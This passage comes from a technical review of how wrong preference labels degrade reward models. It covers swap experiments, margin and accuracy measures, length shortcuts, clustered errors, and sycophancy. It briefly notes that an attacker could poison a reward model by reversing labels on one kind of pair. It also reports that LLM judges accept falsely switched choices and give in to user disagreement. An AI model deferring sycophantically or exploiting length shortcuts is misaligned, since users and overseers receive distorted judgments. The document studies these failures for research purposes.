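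Wu suggests that Gemma's higher ED50 reflects its size. Larger models may well cope better with wrong labels, but that alone would not explain an ED50 above 25%, because a model that learned more from each label should come closer to the ideal result. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because Gemma and DeBERTa differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate.

Short training is another possible reason. If Gemma stopped before its margins had grown as large as the original labels would support, its baseline was too low, and halving it would take more swaps. But the simplest version of this explanation also predicts halving at a swap rate of 25% or less. Suppose each pair has its own margin, which starts at zero and moves down the slope of the loss. The first steps are then proportional to q′ − ½, which a swap rate of ε multiplies by 1 − 2ε. The swapped margin starts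 at that fraction of the unswapped one and never rises above that fraction later, so at a swap rate of 25% it is at most half as large, however early training stops.

Real training is more complicated. Wu used a trainer from the TRL library, whose default optimizer, AdamW, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This rescaling could partly make up for the weaker signal in swapped labels. The pairs also share one network, so training on some pairs changes the margins of others. Either effect might raise the ED50, but Wu did not test either one.

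Chance is a third possibility, since Gemma's confidence interval just reaches 25%. More seeds, a few swap rates between 30 and 50%, and a longer training run would help distinguish these explanations. The upper end of the range was measured but has no good explanation yet, so it is risky to apply to other models.

### From added swaps to total errors

The ED50 counts only the labels Wu reversed. Labels that were already wrong affected the unswapped runs too, so the margin Wu halved was probably smaller than correct labels would have produced. Wu acknowledges this and says that the swap rates add to the existing noise and that the ED50 should be read against total noise.

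The table combines the two rates as b + ε − 2bε, where b is the baseline noise and ε is the swap rate. The total is lower than the sum of the two rates because some swaps correct wrong labels. The formula assumes that the original errors are random.

| Baseline noise | Total at DeBERTa's ED50 (16.3%) | Total at Gemma's ED50 (32.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| 12.5% | 24.7% | 37.0% |
| 24.5% | 32.8% | 41.1% |
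| 37% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

With a baseline of 12.5%, the middle of Wu's estimate of 10 to 15%, the range becomes about 25 to 37% wrong labels in total. With the 24.5% that the simple conversion gives for the same dataset, it becomes about 33 to 41%. The last row assumes that Anthropic's researchers were always right when they disagreed with the crowdworkers.

This uncertainty makes the range hard to use as a standard for other datasets. Suppose a developer knew that 30% of the labels in a new dataset were wrong. That would be above DeBERTa's halving point of 24.7% if the baseline is 12.5%, but below the halving point of 32.8% if the baseline is 24.5%. The developer would also need to know which pairs had the wrong labels, since Wu found that swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage than the same number of random swaps.

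The test labels probably contain errors at a similar rate. If those errors are random, they don't affect the ED50, because they multiply the expected mean margin by 1 − 2b at every swap rate, including zero.

Random errors in the test labels, however, make every change in accuracy look smaller. If 24.5% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly scores only 75.5%. On correct labels, DeBERTa's 67% would be about 84%, and its 4.5-point drop at a swap rate of 30% would be almost nine points. Accuracy may therefore look stable partly because of errors in the test set.

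### Evidence from other models and datasets

Commercial reward models often have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, which makes them much larger than the two Wu tested. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more wrong labels if the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma reflects a trend, but that they may also learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same margin measurement for a larger model or another dataset. The available comparisons mostly use accuracy.

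The closest experiment, in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), uses the same Anthropic data to train Pythia-2.8B with DPO, so the accuracy figures come from rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities. Accuracy was 63.3% with no labels flipped, 62.3% with 10% flipped at random, 62.9% with 20%, 58.5% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%.

Pythia's accuracy fell by 1.0 point at 10% and 4.8 points at 30%, very close to DeBERTa's drops of 0.9 and 4.5, although Pythia is more than 30 times larger. Accuracy at 20% was slightly higher than at 10%, so differences of about half a point are probably noise. The results support Wu's finding that accuracy falls slowly on these data, and they show no sign that the larger model lost less.

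Shen and colleagues compared models of several sizes on HH-RLHF after flipping 30% of the labels. They reported how much of its best test accuracy each model kept.

| Reward model | Share of best accuracy kept on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 88.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 78.9% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 92.7% |

By the same measure, Wu's DeBERTa kept about 93% of its best accuracy, more than any of these larger models. Llama2-7B's 78.9% understates the damage, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If its best accuracy was around 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%. The chat version did better, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

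Shen and colleagues also tested UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of preferences from the website LMSYS Arena. On all four datasets, Llama2-7B kept a smaller share of its accuracy than TinyLlama-1B did. The four models kept 93 to 95% of their accuracy on UltraFeedback, so if accuracy is any guide to margins, a range measured on HH-RLHF may be too pessimistic for some other datasets.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in these comparisons, which has 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 with a loss that uses the strength of each preference. The labels run from −3 to 3, and the researchers replaced 25, 50 or 75% of them with random values from that scale. A random value reverses the original preference only about three times in seven, so these replacements reversed roughly 11, 21 or 32% of the labels and turned some others into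 ties.

On RewardBench, a public set of test pairs for reward models, the score fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%. These drops are larger than DeBERTa's at similar rates of reversal. But the model started from a higher score than DeBERTa, and Afsharrad and colleagues used a single seed and five passes over the data. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, replacing a quarter of the labels made no difference. The results are too mixed to show whether an 8-billion-parameter model tolerates more or fewer wrong labels than DeBERTa.

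Aouad and colleagues trained models of three sizes from the same family, which could have provided a cleaner comparison, but they used noisy labels only for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models and did not report margins. The idea that tolerance rises with size therefore still depends on the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma, and the accuracy results from larger models do not support it.

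## Why accuracy and benchmark scores barely move

Wu's DeBERTa lost half of its mean reward margin while its pairwise accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Much of this gap arises because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the difference. Common tests of reward models also understate real losses.

### Only the order of the scores counts

Suppose a reward model gives three test pairs margins of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2. If swapped labels halve every score, the margins become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and accuracy is still three out of three. Accuracy falls only when a margin drops below zero, and shrinkage alone can't cause that without some other distortion of the scores. Small margins are the first to turn negative. An error that lowered each margin by 0.15 would leave all three pairs correct before the halving but make the third wrong after it.

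Shen and colleagues observed this pattern in all four of their models and on all four datasets. They report that performance did not change until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels, both on each dataset's own test pairs and on RewardBench. Meanwhile, the probabilities the models gave to the chosen responses clustered around 0.5. Some datasets produced more confident models than others when no labels were flipped, but this difference disappeared with enough flips. Shen and colleagues concluded that flipped labels mostly make a reward model less certain and seldom reverse its predictions, which is also how the ideal model behaves.

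However, "unaffected" is too strong for their own figures. The table shows what share of its best accuracy each model kept when 30% of labels were flipped, on the three datasets other than HH-RLHF.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

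Every model lost at least 4.6% of its accuracy. Llama2-7B is a clear exception to the general stability, since it kept only 84.9% of its accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues do not explain why.

### A few points can be a large share of what the model learned

A reward model that guesses at random ranks half of all pairs correctly, so only accuracy above 50% reflects skill. DeBERTa lost all 17.4 of its points above 50% when Wu swapped half the labels. Dividing each smaller drop by 17.4 gives the share of its skill that the model lost.

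| Swap rate | Drop in accuracy (Wu) | Share of skill above chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

A drop of 4.5 points sounds minor, but it removed about a quarter of what DeBERTa had learned about ranking responses.

Shen and colleagues reported accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy, which understates losses even more. A model that starts at 70% and keeps 95% of its accuracy ends at 66.5%, so it has lost 17.5% of its accuracy above the 50% expected by chance. If Llama2-7B also started at about 70% on HH-RLHF, it lost almost three quarters of its accuracy above chance.

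Measuring accuracy relative to chance closes only part of the gap between accuracy and margin. When 16.3% of the labels were swapped, DeBERTa's margin halved, but its accuracy above chance fell by roughly 11%. Most of the difference must arise because shrinking a margin does not change the order of the scores.

Small drops are also hard to separate from chance. Wu's test set has 8,552 pairs, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The 0.9-point drop at a swap rate of 10% is within that range. RewardBench has only about 3,000 pairs, so its overall score is less certain, and its category scores are even less certain.

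### Wrong test labels compress differences

Errors in the test labels also hide part of any change in accuracy, and the swap formula gives the amount. If a random share η of the test labels is wrong, and a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, then

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)a

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%. The ten-point loss in accuracy lowers the score by only five points. Because even a perfect model would score only about 75%, a developer may mistake the 90% model for a mediocre one.

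Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same relationship for any number of classes c. Random label errors multiply every difference in accuracy by 1 − cη/(c − 1). They tested this by training a network on images of handwritten digits (c = 10) with 36% of the labels wrong. After each pass through the data, the network's accuracy on noisy labels was almost exactly what the formula predicts from its accuracy on correct ones.

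Label errors shrink measured differences in accuracy more for preference labels than for labels with many classes. At a 36% error rate, the measured difference is 60% of the true difference with ten classes, but only 28% with two. With only two responses to choose from, a wrong prediction always matches a wrong label and is counted as correct. In digit classification, a wrong prediction usually differs from a wrong label, so it is still counted as an error.

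Subtracting one half from both sides of the two-class formula shows that random errors in the test labels multiply any model's accuracy above chance by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is therefore the same on noisy and correct labels. For DeBERTa at a swap rate of 30%, it would be about 26% on either. This share is thus a better figure to report than the raw drop, but reporting it doesn't remove the extra sampling error. Detecting differences half as large takes at least four times as many test pairs.

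The formula assumes that every test label is equally likely to be wrong. In practice, errors are probably more common on near-ties, which are also the pairs whose order changes most easily when swaps distort the scores. If 40% of the test labels on the affected pairs are wrong, a ten-point loss in true accuracy lowers measured accuracy by only two points. This could help explain why, at a swap rate of 10%, DeBERTa's ranking changed on 11.3% of test pairs but its accuracy fell by less than one point.

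Errors that are not uniformly random can also make the wrong model look best. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random errors are the only kind that always leave the most accurate model with the highest expected score. In one example, 42% of the labels were wrong because particular classes were confused with each other. Choosing the size of a decision tree by its accuracy on those labels gave a tree 18% less accurate than the best one.

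Toner and Storkey used noisy labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, in 60 combinations of image dataset and loss function. In 93% of them, the final accuracy was as good as with correct labels, or the difference was within the uncertainty of the runs. So a noisy test set may often identify the better of two checkpoints while greatly understating the gap between them. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on reward models.

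### Calibration error can improve as the labels get worse

A developer who knows that accuracy misses changes in confidence might check calibration instead. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Researchers calculate it by sorting predictions into bins by probability, comparing each bin's average probability with the share of its predictions that were right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

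Shen and colleagues found that this error fell as they flipped more labels. For UltraFeedback, it dropped from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% flipped, so the reward model trained on worse labels was about twice as good by this measure.

A reward model can have zero calibration error and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Shen and colleagues enter each test pair twice, once in each order, so the preferred response comes first in exactly half of the entries. If a model always gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, all its predictions fall in one bin, where they match the observed frequency of 50%, and its calibration error is zero. Reward models move toward this constant 50% prediction as the share of flipped labels approaches one half.

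At lower rates, flips can reduce calibration error by correcting overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the response it scores higher in every pair but is right on only 80% of pairs, a gap of 15 points. After training on noisier labels, it assigns 70% and is right on 76%. The gap has shrunk to six points, although accuracy has fallen by four points and the typical margin size has fallen from 2.94 to 0.85.

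Reward models can be badly overconfident on benchmarks. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and examined the model's 433 errors on RewardBench. On average, the wrong response scored 3.8 points higher than the right one, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 98% that the wrong response was better. Some errors had margins close to 20. Shrinking such margins would make the probabilities more realistic without improving the ranking.

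Swapped training labels would make a model that was well calibrated at the start less calibrated on correct test labels. If 90% of people prefer one response, the ideal model predicts 90% without swaps but 66% when 30% of labels are swapped, a calibration error of 24 points. If the test labels have the same random errors as the training labels, however, 66% of them will favor that response, and the measured calibration error is zero again. So whether calibration error rises or falls depends on the model's initial confidence and on the test labels, and a low value is not evidence that the training labels are good.

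### An average score can combine small and large losses

Benchmark scores usually average several kinds of test, and scores on some may fall more than on others. The clearest example is the experiment in which Afsharrad and colleagues replaced HelpSteer2 labels with random values. The table shows the RewardBench scores by category.

| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
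|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

With half the labels replaced, Safety fell by 1.9 points, Chat Hard by 9.2 and Reasoning by 18.5. The model lost about 5% of its accuracy above the 50% chance level on Safety, 40% on Chat Hard and 61% on Reasoning. For the average score, the loss was 25%, which isn't close to any of these. A developer who checked only Safety would have concluded that the labels were fine.

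Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal, which survives more noise. This is plausible because a refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart. The Chat Hard result is also believable because the score fell at every step.

The Reasoning scores are harder to trust. They rose again when three quarters of the labels were random, and the model trained entirely on random labels still got 66.8%. That model learned nothing about reasoning from its labels, so something else must have helped it, such as a difference in style between the right and wrong answers. If a model can reach 67% this way, 50% is the wrong baseline for the category, and some of the 18.5-point drop could be random variation in a single run.

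Shen and colleagues saw no significant change in RewardBench's Chat and Safety categories until they had flipped 40% of the labels. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of their models performed too poorly from the start for the benchmark to detect damage, because when a model is close to guessing, its score can barely fall. Their finding that RewardBench scores are stable therefore comes mainly from the easier categories.

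### "50% noise" can mean very different things

Whether a model can still work at "50% noise" depends on how the researchers corrupted the labels. Flipping a random half of the labels removes all information about preferences, but when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of theirs with random values, most of the original signal remained.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls random swapping the standard procedure. The table compares it with three alternatives.

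| What happens to half of the labels | Share of all labels reversed |
|---|---|
| The experimenter swaps them | 50% |
| A coin flip replaces each one | 25% |
| A random value on a seven-point scale replaces each one | about 21% |
| Each one moves one step up or down the seven-point scale | none, though some become ties |

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested noise that moves labels by one step. When they moved every label, which they call 100% corruption, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly above the 84.3% without noise. A shift of one step can turn "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but not into "worse."

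Other experiments let the noise rate depend on the score gap between the two responses instead of setting it directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who choose the truly better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference between the true scores and β sets how careful the annotators are. Labels are random when β is 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. At the default β of 1, annotators mislabel about 48% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.1, but only about 5% of pairs whose scores differ by 3.

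Aouad and colleagues drew their labels in this way too, so their figure of 33.6% contradictory labels isn't comparable to a swap rate.

These differences explain why the results of Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, are compatible with those of Afsharrad and colleagues. Jian and colleagues randomly flipped labels and retrained a Bradley-Terry reward model. Its best RewardBench score declined steadily as they flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels, and it fell to chance at 50%. Afsharrad and colleagues' model still scored 75.7% at "50%" because that setting reversed only about a fifth of its labels.

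Accuracy declines steadily, though only a little at low flip rates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is unaffected until 30 or 40% of labels are flipped. Jian and colleagues saw losses at 10 to 20% even though they reported the best score reached at any point in training, which should be a forgiving measure. Wu also measured a drop at 10%.

Jian and colleagues also tested a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better. Such a model can compare responses before any training on preference labels, and this one scored 81.4% on RewardBench before that training.

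| Labels flipped | Start | Step 64 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the model learned more slowly but ended up scoring slightly higher than it did with correct labels, so the final scores don't show the slowdown. Correct labels raised the model's starting score by just over five points, so it would have stayed above 80% even if it had learned nothing from them. With half the labels reversed, however, the model lost the ability it started with.

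### Length can stand in for quality

A damaged reward model can keep some of its accuracy by relying on surface features that correlate with good answers. Length is the best-studied of these. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward scores correlated strongly with length. On two of its datasets, policy training raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, and the reward improved little among answers of similar length.

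Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of test pairs. A model that ignored content and always preferred the longer response would then be 58% accurate. That is 8 points above chance, nearly half of DeBERTa's margin over chance.

Wu measured how closely DeBERTa's scores followed length on all 17,104 test responses. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well two quantities fit a straight line, was 0.16 without swaps. It rose to 0.22 at swap rates of 10 and 20% and to 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu's main text describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but this mixes two measures, because 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order. By the Pearson measure, the scores of the model trained with half its labels swapped followed length no more closely than those of the model trained without swaps.

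Wu attributes the low Pearson value at 50% to scores being compressed toward zero. Compression alone can't explain it, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the correlation. A curved relationship between length and score, or a few extremely long responses, could produce a low Pearson value alongside a higher Spearman one.

Wu also writes that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length, but this overstates the correlation of 0.39 between score and length. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the longer of two randomly chosen responses scores higher about 63% of the time at that correlation, compared with about 55% at 0.16 and 59% at 0.29.

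The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 still suggests that swaps made the model rely more on length. Random swaps weaken the evidence for every feature equally, but length is easier to learn because a network can detect it in any response. Learning what makes an explanation accurate takes many consistent labels, so as the labels get noisier, the model is likely to keep learning length after it stops learning accuracy. This can't explain the Spearman value at 50%, since swapping half the labels also removes any preference for length from the data. The model's preference for length at that point may come from how the pretrained network responds to long texts.

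Wu suggests that accuracy is so stable partly because models increasingly rely on surface features. This effect was probably small in this experiment. The model trained with half its labels swapped had the highest rank correlation with length but ranked the test pairs no better than chance, so relying on length that much evidently improved its accuracy very little on HH-RLHF.

RM-Bench offers a more direct test because it varies the style of its responses separately from their content. The better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, while the worse response has it in Hard pairs. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the training labels, the score on Easy pairs rose from 86.2% to 88.6%, while the score on Hard pairs fell from 41.8% to 34.6%. The overall average fell by only 2.5 points. A model that relied more on style and less on content would produce this pattern.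 However, the pattern did not appear when they replaced a quarter of the labels, and they trained only one model at each rate.

Jian and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for PaTaRM, their generative reward model, which scores each response against written criteria. Its best score was higher with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none, and they argue that mild noise keeps the model from relying on shortcuts. They did not measure its use of length or style, so this explanation is untested. Their ordinary Bradley-Terry model did not benefit from flipped labels.

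## Label errors that are not random

Most of the calculations so far assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Real errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of pairs, because the things that mislead labelers, such as a confident tone or an unfamiliar topic, appear in only some responses. When errors cluster, the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage.

### When most labels on one kind of pair are wrong

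*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the swap formula with a separate error rate, ε(x), for each pair. A reward model that fits the labels exactly therefore learns the right order for a pair when that pair's error rate is below 50% and the wrong order when it is above 50%, even if the average error rate across all pairs is low.

Suppose every pair has one right answer and 5% of pairs share a feature, such as one response agreeing with a mistaken user while the other corrects the mistake. If 80% of the labels on these pairs are wrong and all other labels are right, the overall error rate is only 4%. On these pairs, an ideal model would learn a margin of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, between the rewards of the better and worse responses, so it would give the worse response an 80% chance of being preferred. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the dataset,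 the model would still rank every pair correctly.

A test set with the same kind of errors would hide the problem, and a developer who chose between models by accuracy could pick the worse one. A model that has learned the wrong preference would score 99%, because it matches all the labels on ordinary pairs and 80% of those on the special ones. A model that ranks every pair correctly would score 96%.

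The reversal also depends on whether the model can tell these pairs from others. If it treats them the same as a separate 15% of pairs that are all labeled correctly, only a fifth of the labels in the combined group are wrong, and the model learns the right preference. A larger model that can recognize the feature might therefore learn an error that a small model avoids. This is one more reason to doubt that tolerance for wrong labels simply rises with model size.

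*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts two pairs of responses to show why error rates vary. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, so annotators will rarely disagree. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and either choice is reasonable. Noisy labels alone generally don't reveal the error rate for each kind of pair, so the paper's method for clustered noise also needs a small set of trusted labels. A developer with only the original labels therefore can't easily check whether the error rate for some kind of pair has passed 50%. An attacker can exploit this by reversing the labels on only one kind of pair.

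### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

Wu tested clustered errors by training one set of models with the labels reversed on the 30% of pairs with the highest reward margins, and another set with the labels reversed on the 30% with the lowest.

| Labels reversed | DeBERTa's preference flip rate (Wu) |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | 20.4% |
| 30% with the highest margins | 23% |
| 30% with the lowest margins | 40% |
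| Random 50% | 43.7% |

Reversing the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma. It damaged DeBERTa almost as much, measured by flip rate, as swapping half of all labels at random. Reversing the highest-margin pairs left the signal largely intact.

Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. The logistic loss does produce larger gradients on these pairs than on pairs the model already ranks confidently. But if labelers are split on close pairs, most of these gradients cancel out.

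The result is also hard to interpret because Wu does not say which model ranked the pairs, or whether "lowest margin" is signed or absolute. Pairs with the lowest absolute margins are near-ties, while in pairs with the lowest signed margins the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, often because the label is wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that reversing the labels with the lowest signed margins improved reward models, so if Wu used signed margins, the swaps should have helped.

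A rough calculation shows what to expect in each case. Suppose a reward model trained on the original labels ranked the pairs, and that it agrees with 68% of those labels overall, close to DeBERTa's accuracy on the test set: 55% in the closest 30% of pairs, 65% in the middle 40%, and 85% in the clearest 30%.

| Labels reversed | Labels that still agree with the ranking model, if margins are absolute | The same, if margins are signed |
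|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% |
| Random 30% | 57% | 57% |
| 30% with the lowest margins | 65% | 98% |
| 30% with the highest margins | 47% | 38% |

The signed reading looks very unlikely. After that swap, 98% of labels would agree with the original model, so a new model trained on them should not have different preferences on 40% of test pairs. Wu also calls the low-margin pairs ambiguous, which fits the absolute reading.

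But even on the absolute reading, the calculation predicts roughly the opposite of what Wu measured. Labels on near-ties are already split almost evenly, so reversing them all should change little, while reversing the labels on the clearest pairs should remove nearly all of the signal.

They could be reconciled if the ranking came from a different kind of model, or if the low-margin pairs had consistent labels that the ranking model had failed to learn. It would help to know how often the original labels agreed with the ranking model in each group. For now, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters a great deal, and weaker evidence that close pairs matter most.

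Another experiment suggests that clear pairs matter more for the text a model writes. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3b on UltraFeedback with extra labels for which of two preferences was stronger. When every preference was equally represented in this extra data, the model had the best accuracy on test pairs, about eight points above the nearest standard method. When stronger preferences appeared more often, accuracy was lower but the answers the model wrote were better. The researchers conclude that gaining accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make a model's writing worse. Errors on clear pairs could therefore do more harm to the policy, even if errors on near-ties change more rankings.

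### Three kinds of noise with similar effects

Gao and colleagues concluded that the error rate matters and the type of noise does not, which seems to contradict Wu. They sampled pairs of summaries and dialogue responses and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then introduced errors in three ways and trained policies on the resulting data with DPO. At equal error rates, the policies' win rates against the starting model did not differ significantly.

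Their random noise is uniform swapping, and their stochastic noise draws each label from a Bradley-Terry probability based on the gold scores. Their Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's gold score and marks the response with the higher total as preferred. The table uses the settings that gave 30% errors on the dialogue data and compares them with Wu's targeted swaps on the absolute reading.

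| Source of errors (30% overall) | Chance of error on a near-tie (score gap 0.1) | Chance of error on a clear pair (score gap 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Gao and colleagues) | 30% | 30% |
| Stochastic noise (Gao and colleagues) | 48% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise (Gao and colleagues) | 48% | 11% |
| Lowest-margin swaps (Wu) | 100% | 0% |
| Highest-margin swaps (Wu) | 0% | 100% |

In all three of Gao and colleagues' conditions, the better response remains the more likely choice on every pair, however small the gap, so an ideal model with enough labels would still learn the right order. Wu reversed every selected label, so an ideal model would learn the wrong order on those pairs. The finding that noise types are interchangeable therefore applies only when the chance of a wrong label is below 50% on every pair, which excludes the 5% example above.

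This explains only part of the disagreement with Wu. If labels on a near-tie originally split 55 to 45, reversing them all gives 45 to 55, which is close to the coin flips that stochastic noise produces. The 50% limit can account for the damage Wu saw only if labelers had mostly agreed on the low-margin pairs. The experiments also measured different things, since Gao and colleagues looked at trained policies' responses and Wu at reward models' scores.

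### People and AI judges who accept a switched choice

Wu's human study tested whether annotators would notice if the wrong choice was recorded. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people picked which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the other photo. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. In half of the trials, a new page then showed them one response, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to explain their choice. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine participants missed all four.

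In one trial, a participant picked a response linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as accurate.

However, most participants did not clearly adopt the switched response in this way. Of the explanations, 21% drew on the switched response, 34.5% fit the response the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Nine people who had raised no objection during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed something odd and carried on.

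The 91% is also not a label error rate, because ordinary annotation records the original click and nobody switches the responses afterwards. The study shows that if a software fault reversed some labels, asking annotators to explain their choices would probably not reveal it. This may not hold for professional work, because many annotation tools keep both responses on the screen. Language models did the first coding of the explanations, but the main question was whether a person had objected to the switch, which was simple to code.

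Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. After each model had chosen a response and given its reasons, the experimenter calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When the first answer contained no reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave in far more often to open disagreement, at a median rate of 91.4% when the experimenter described the choice correctly but urged them to reconsider.

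These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and other wording might give different results. Compliance matters more for clustered errors than choice blindness does. If a judge defers to the opinion a user states in the conversation, its errors will cluster in conversations where the user is wrong.

Wu's argument that switched choices would fall mainly on close pairs has less support. It rests on the finding that the AI judges accepted a false account more readily when their first preference was "weak." But Wu counted a preference as weak when the judge had picked the response that the human label rejected, and a judge can disagree with a label while being very confident in its choice.

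### Inconsistent ratings that lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that careless answers often lean one way. Such answers would be fairly harmless if they were equally likely to go in either direction. The paper examines two datasets in which the same people rated identical or very similar material more than once.

Annotators sometimes give very different ratings to the same text, or to texts that mean much the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings for chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent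 meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

PluriHarms annotators who were less consistent than the median rated requests as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. If the consistent annotators are right, wrong ratings outnumbered right ones on these requests, and more ratings from the same mix of people would not have corrected those verdicts.

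It is less clear whether the consistent annotators are right. A person can be consistently mistaken, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect people who understand "helpful" differently. The rating scale may also explain some of the correlation, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also change some close majorities, so bias may not account for the full 18.6%.

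Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of single items and leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so inconsistent annotators are hard to screen out in advance.

### A preference for agreement

The 5% example involved sycophantic responses, meaning ones that endorse a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias toward such responses reaches the reward model.

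They consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Only these mixed pairs can directly raise the scores of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones. For each pair, take the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing response, and average them over all mixed pairs for the prompt:

B = average of ln(P(agree preferred) / P(correct preferred))

If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal reward model gives agreeing responses a higher mean score exactly when B is positive. If they don't quite follow it, the same holds as long as B is large enough compared with the model's errors.

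B averages log-odds, so its sign may not match the majority preference. Suppose an agreeing response is compared with ten different corrections. Labelers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. Then B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher mean score even though labelers prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons.

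Random errors can undo this. With 20% of labels swapped at random, the two probabilities become 56% and 20.6%, and B rises to about +0.08. If these are the only comparisons, the reward model now scores the agreeing response above the average correction. Because random swaps shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, they can let a mild bias determine which response scores higher.

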